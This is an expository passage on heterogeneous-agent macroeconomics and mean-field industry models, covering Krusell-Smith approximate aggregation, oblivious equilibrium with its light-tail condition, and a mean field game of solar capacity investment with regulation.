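*Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (Krusell and Smith, 1998) adds aggregate shocks to Aiyagari's model. In good times, productivity is 1% above normal and unemployment is 4%. In bad times, productivity is 1% below normal and unemployment is 10%. These shocks make prices change over time. To decide how much to save, a household must forecast next quarter's capital, which depends on everyone's saving and so on the whole distribution of wealth.

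Krusell and Smith let households use a much simpler forecast, in which next quarter's average capital $K'$ depends only on today's average capital $K$ and on whether times are good or bad. They find the forecasting rule in four steps.

1. Guess a linear rule for $\log K'$ in good times and another for bad times.
2. Solve the household's problem, assuming that it forecasts with these rules.
3. Simulate a large population that behaves this way, and record average capital in each quarter.
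4. Fit new rules to the simulated data, and repeat until they match the rules that households use.

The procedure ends with

$$\text{good times:}\quad \log K' = 0.095 + 0.962\log K , \qquad\qquad \text{bad times:}\quad \log K' = 0.085 + 0.965\log K .$$

Each rule has an $R^2$ of 0.999998, so it explains all but two millionths of the variance in next quarter's log capital. Krusell and Smith call this *approximate aggregation*. It occurs because most households save nearly the same share of extra wealth, as described above. The households that save differently are poor, so they own too little capital to affect the total much.

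The model assumes a continuum of households, although the simulation in step 3 uses 5,000. Krusell and Smith also do not prove that their equilibrium is close to one in which households use the whole distribution. Their evidence that it is close is how well the rules fit.

Den Haan (2010), in *Assessing the Accuracy of the Aggregate Law of Motion in Models with Heterogeneous Agents*, shows that $R^2$ is a poor test of a forecasting rule. It measures forecasts only one quarter ahead, each starting from the true value of capital, so errors cannot build up. If log capital has a standard deviation of 3% and the rule misses by 0.03% each quarter, the $R^2$ is 0.9999. But if the errors keep the same sign for a long time and the rule has a slope of 0.962, they accumulate to about 26 times their quarterly size, leaving the forecast wrong by 0.8%. Den Haan recommends running the rule on its own for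 many periods and comparing the result with the simulated economy. Krusell and Smith's rules would still do well, because their typical error in good times is 0.0028%, and even errors that never changed sign would add up to less than 0.1%.

Approximate aggregation can fail if groups that own a lot of capital save differently and their shares change. Suppose one group saves 95% of each extra unit of wealth and another saves 60%. If 1% of the economy's wealth moves from the first group to the second, total wealth stays the same, but next period's capital is lower by 0.35% of current wealth. A forecast based on total capital misses this, unless such transfers always occur with the same changes in capital or productivity.

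In models of financial crises, the split of wealth between financial firms and households often matters for investment. Fernández-Villaverde, Hurtado and Nuño (2023) study such an economy in *Financial Frictions and the Wealth Distribution*. Their forecasting rule uses two aggregates and is so nonlinear that they fit it with a neural network.

### Can households forecast a distribution?

Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that economists should stop assuming that households have rational expectations about equilibrium prices. With aggregate shocks, a fully rational household must forecast the distribution of wealth to forecast the interest rate. Its value function therefore depends on the whole distribution and solves the master equation.

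The criticism is that real people do not forecast this way and that the assumption makes the models so hard to solve that economists avoid questions in which large shocks matter, such as financial crises. Moll asks that any replacement be tractable, agree with evidence on what people expect, and let expectations adjust when policy changes. In one candidate, households forecast prices directly, for instance from past prices or in the way people report in surveys. Markets still clear in each period, but the distribution no longer enters the household's problem.

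Little of this applies to Aiyagari's stationary economy. Prices there are constant, so a household needs to know only today's wage and interest rate.

Krusell and Smith's result is also a partial defence of models with aggregate shocks. They suggested that one could see their households as boundedly rational. The forecast these households need is not demanding, since anyone who knows the current interest rate and the state of the economy can work out average capital. When approximate aggregation holds, a household would gain almost nothing from studying the full distribution, so it matters little whether people could.

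*Using the Sequence-Space Jacobian to Solve and Estimate Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (Auclert, Bardóczy and colleagues, 2021) avoids the master equation by studying small aggregate shocks around a stationary equilibrium. To a first approximation, households then need only the expected paths of prices. This makes the models fast enough to fit to data, but it leaves out how aggregate risk affects behaviour.

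Both defences are weakest in the crises that concern Moll most. In those crises, shocks are large, simple forecasting rules may fail, and it is hardest to believe that households have worked out the right complicated rules.

### Firms that ignore their rivals' current states

A firm can set its own price and still be negligible. In many industry models, each firm sells a distinct product at a markup but ignores its effect on the industry as a whole. It takes the distribution of its competitors as given.

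In *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (2008), Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy study industries in which firms invest to improve their products. A firm's state is the quality of its product, $x = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and investment raises it with some probability. A firm can leave if it receives a good enough offer for its assets, and new firms can enter at a cost $\kappa$. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each decision depends on how many rivals are at each quality level. For 20 firms and 40 quality levels, storing such a strategy would take more than 20 million gigabytes.

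In an *oblivious equilibrium*, a firm instead looks only at its own quality and at the long-run average state of the industry. Three conditions define it:

- Each firm's investment and exit rule is optimal if the industry always stays at its long-run average.
- The average that firms assume is the one their behaviour produces. If $\lambda$ firms enter per period on average, all at quality $x_0$, and a new firm has probability $P^k(x_0,x)$ of being active at quality $x$ after $k$ periods, the expected number of firms at $x$ is
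$$\tilde s(x) = \lambda\sum_{k=0}^\infty P^k(x_0,x) .$$
- If firms enter, the expected discounted profit from entering equals the entry cost $\kappa$.

The computation grows with the number of quality levels but not with the number of firms.

The actual industry fluctuates around its average. Weintraub and colleagues assume that the number of entrants follows a Poisson distribution and show that, in the long run, the number of firms does too. Its standard deviation is therefore 14% of the mean in an industry that averages 50 firms, and 1.4% in one that averages 5,000.

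This model starts with a finite number of firms, and a theorem links it to the simpler problem. Weintraub and colleagues study how much a firm could gain by tracking its rivals while all other firms stay oblivious. As the market grows, this gain goes to zero on average over the industry's likely states, but it may not be small in an unlikely state, such as one in which half of a firm's rivals have just left. The proof resembles the four-step proof for approximate Nash equilibria.

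The theorem covers only shocks that hit individual firms. Oblivious firms cannot sustain collusion, because collusion requires firms to monitor one another. Weintraub and colleagues considered a version in which firms track a few summary statistics, as Krusell and Smith's households do, but could not prove that it approximates a Markov perfect equilibrium.

Hopenhayn (1992), in *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, assumed a continuum of firms and an industry whose state never changes. *Industry Dynamics* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2010) shows that such models approximate large finite industries, under a condition on the size of the largest firms.

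### Why the largest firms matter

The mean-field approximation can be inaccurate when one firm dominates, even if the industry has many firms. Weintraub and colleagues give the example of Microsoft in the software industry, and Aumann used General Motors as a similar example. A software firm that ignored Microsoft's current products would make poor decisions even if it had thousands of other rivals.

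Their condition limits how much very large firms can matter. Let $g(x)$ be the largest relative change in any firm's profit, per unit of change in the share of firms at quality $x$. Let $\tilde x$ be the quality of a randomly chosen firm in the oblivious equilibrium. The *light-tail condition* requires that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there be a quality level $z$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(\tilde x)\,\mathbf 1_{\{\tilde x > z\}}\right] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every market size,}$$

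where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if $\tilde x$ is above $z$ and 0 otherwise. Firms above $z$ may be influential, but they must be rare enough that their combined influence is small, and this must remain true as the market grows.

In the logit model, a standard model of demand, $g(x)$ is proportional to $x^\theta$, where $\theta$ measures how much consumers value quality. If $\theta$ is below 1, it is enough for average quality to stay bounded as the market grows. Log-normal distributions with bounded parameters satisfy this, but a Pareto distribution with parameter one does not, because its mean is infinite.

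If we rank the firms in an industry by size, their size falls roughly like 1/rank when the Pareto parameter is one and like $1/\sqrt{\text{rank}}$ when it is two.

| Number of firms | Largest firm's market share if size falls like 1/rank | If size falls like $1/\sqrt{\text{rank}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 0.05% |

In the middle column, the leader keeps 7% of the market even with a million firms. This case is plausible, since Axtell (2001), in *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes*, found that size is roughly proportional to 1/rank across all US firms, although a single industry can differ.

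The number of firms is a poor guide to the accuracy of the mean-field approximation. In computational experiments, Weintraub and colleagues found that the approximation is often useful with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens. It works well in one of their examples even though the four largest firms have nearly the whole market, but in another it needs more than a thousand firms. The difference depends on market concentration and on how strongly firms' profits respond to one another. An analyst can compute a bound on the error for a particular application.

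### Decreasing and increasing returns to size

The light-tail condition concerns the equilibrium, so it can be checked only after the model is solved. Adlakha and colleagues instead give conditions on the model's ingredients. They consider a general game with a fixed number of players, and an equilibrium, defined for an infinite population, in which each player assumes that the distribution of rivals' states stays at its long-run average. Under their conditions such an equilibrium exists, and its strategy is approximately optimal in a large finite game.

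Roughly, the conditions require *decreasing returns to higher states*, which means that a player who is already far ahead has little reason to go further. In their main example, a firm of quality $x$ that invests $a$ earns

$$\frac{C\,(x+1)^\theta}{\sum_y f(y)\,(y+1)^\theta} - da$$

per period, where $f$ is the distribution of rivals' quality and $C$ and $d$ are constants. Investment succeeds with probability $ha/(1+ha)$, where $h$ measures its effectiveness, and raises quality by one step. Quality also drops by one step with probability $\delta$. The incentive to invest depends on how much one more step adds to the numerator. With $C = 1$, it adds the following amounts.

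| $x+1$ | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1 | 150 |

With $\theta = 0.5$, an extra step in quality is eventually worth less than it costs. Firms at the top stop investing and their quality depreciates, so very high quality stays rare. Adlakha and colleagues prove that whenever $\theta < 1$, an equilibrium exists and approximates large finite industries.

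With $\theta \ge 1$, the gain from another step never shrinks. A leading firm may keep investing and pull ahead without limit, so a stationary equilibrium may not exist. We would also expect a few firms to end up with most of the market, which is when ignoring their current states causes large errors. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the approximation may still work when they do not hold.

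Returns can also increase because firms learn from one another. Suppose that better rivals' research adds up to $\gamma$ to a firm's effective investment. A firm that invests nothing itself then moves up with probability $(1-\delta)h\gamma/(1+h\gamma)$ and down with probability $\delta/(1+h\gamma)$. Its quality tends to fall only if

$$\gamma < \frac{\delta}{(1-\delta)h} .$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $h = 1$, the limit is 0.11. Above it, rivals' research could keep raising a firm's quality even if the firm did nothing.

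Decreasing returns are natural in other applications. Adlakha and colleagues also model firms that bid for supplies and hold them as inventory. Storage is costly, so no firm wants an unlimited stock, and the approximation works under weak assumptions. It is less reliable when firms learn from production, because if experience keeps lowering a firm's costs however much it already has, the most experienced firm may take over the market.

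### Investment in solar power

The renewable-energy game of Campi and Wu, an earlier example of an approximate equilibrium, combines price-taking with common shocks. Producer $i$ has generating capacity $X^i$, which decays at the rate $\delta$ and changes with the rate $\alpha^i$ at which the producer installs or removes equipment:

$$dX^i_t = (-\delta X^i_t + \alpha^i_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW^i_t + \sigma^0\,dW^0_t .$$

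The individual noise stands for local weather and breakdowns, and the common noise for regional weather and changes in policy. Until a final date T, producer $i$ earns

$$X^i_t\left[P(t,\bar X_t) - c_p\right] - c_I\alpha^i_t - c_a(\alpha^i_t)^2$$

per unit of time. Here $P$ is the electricity price, $c_p$ is the running cost, $c_I$ the cost of installation and $c_a$ the cost of adjusting quickly.

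In the mean field game, a producer takes the path of average capacity, and so of the price, as given. Let $Y_t$ be the expected income, after running costs, from a unit of capacity installed at time $t$. The producer installs until the marginal cost $c_I + 2c_a\alpha$ equals $Y_t$, which gives

$$\alpha_t = \frac{Y_t - c_I}{2c_a} .$$

All producers therefore build at the same rate, whatever capacity they already have. For consistency, the average capacity under this rule must produce the prices used to compute $Y_t$. Campi and Wu prove that exactly one equilibrium exists and compute it with neural networks.

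Campi and Wu use cost data for solar power, with a running cost of \$5.65 per megawatt-hour, an installation cost of \$37.35, capacity that decays by 0.5% a year and a price cap of \$300. In one example, average capacity starts at 1,000 megawatt-hours and demand is 1,500, so the price stays at the cap. Producers install new capacity until about 0.13 years before the final date. If noise is ignored, this raises capacity to about 1,050 over a one-year horizon and 1,240 over two years. Campi and Wu conclude that the market would eventually remove the shortage. These numbers depend heavily on the final date, because capacity is worth nothing after it.

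A surplus is harder for the market to correct. If capacity starts at 2,000, the price starts at \$85, and over a one-year horizon a new unit still earns more than it cost to install, so producers keep building for about half a year and capacity stays roughly flat. With a price formula that responds more strongly to surplus capacity, the price starts near \$30 and the surplus slowly shrinks. With a third formula, the price starts at \$232.50 despite the surplus, and capacity keeps growing. Whether the market corrects itself therefore depends mostly on how the price responds to capacity.

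Campi and Wu then add a regulator who moves first and announces a subsidy or tax on installation. The regulator wants a small gap between demand and average capacity, and low spending on subsidies. Unlike the planner in earlier sections, the regulator does not count producers' profits. In a shortage, if the regulator puts enough weight on the gap, the best subsidy at first covers the whole installation cost, but it does not close the gap within a year. In a surplus, the regulator starts with a high tax and lowers it as the surplus shrinks.

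Campi and Wu start from a game with N producers and use an error bound to link the mean-field limit to that game. But the price depends on the producers' average capacity, and the examples compare this average with demand. The model therefore assumes that demand grows in proportion to the number of producers.

The cost data also don't include the adjustment cost $c_a$, which Campi and Wu set to 1. Doubling it would halve the rate of building at any given price path. The simulations can therefore show the direction in which a subsidy or tax works, but not how much solar capacity it would add.
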